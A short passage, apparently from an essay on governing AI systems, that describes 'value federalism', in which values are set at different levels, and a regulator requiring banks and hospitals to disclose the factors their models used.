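The methods can work together if different people set different parts. Nguyen suggests "value federalism", in which a society sets some values for everyone and leaves others to communities or individuals, as federal countries do with laws. For explanations, a regulator could require every bank and hospital to disclose the factors their models actually used. Each hospital could then decide how much accuracy to give up now to help its doctors learn more, which would depend on how often they work without the AI.
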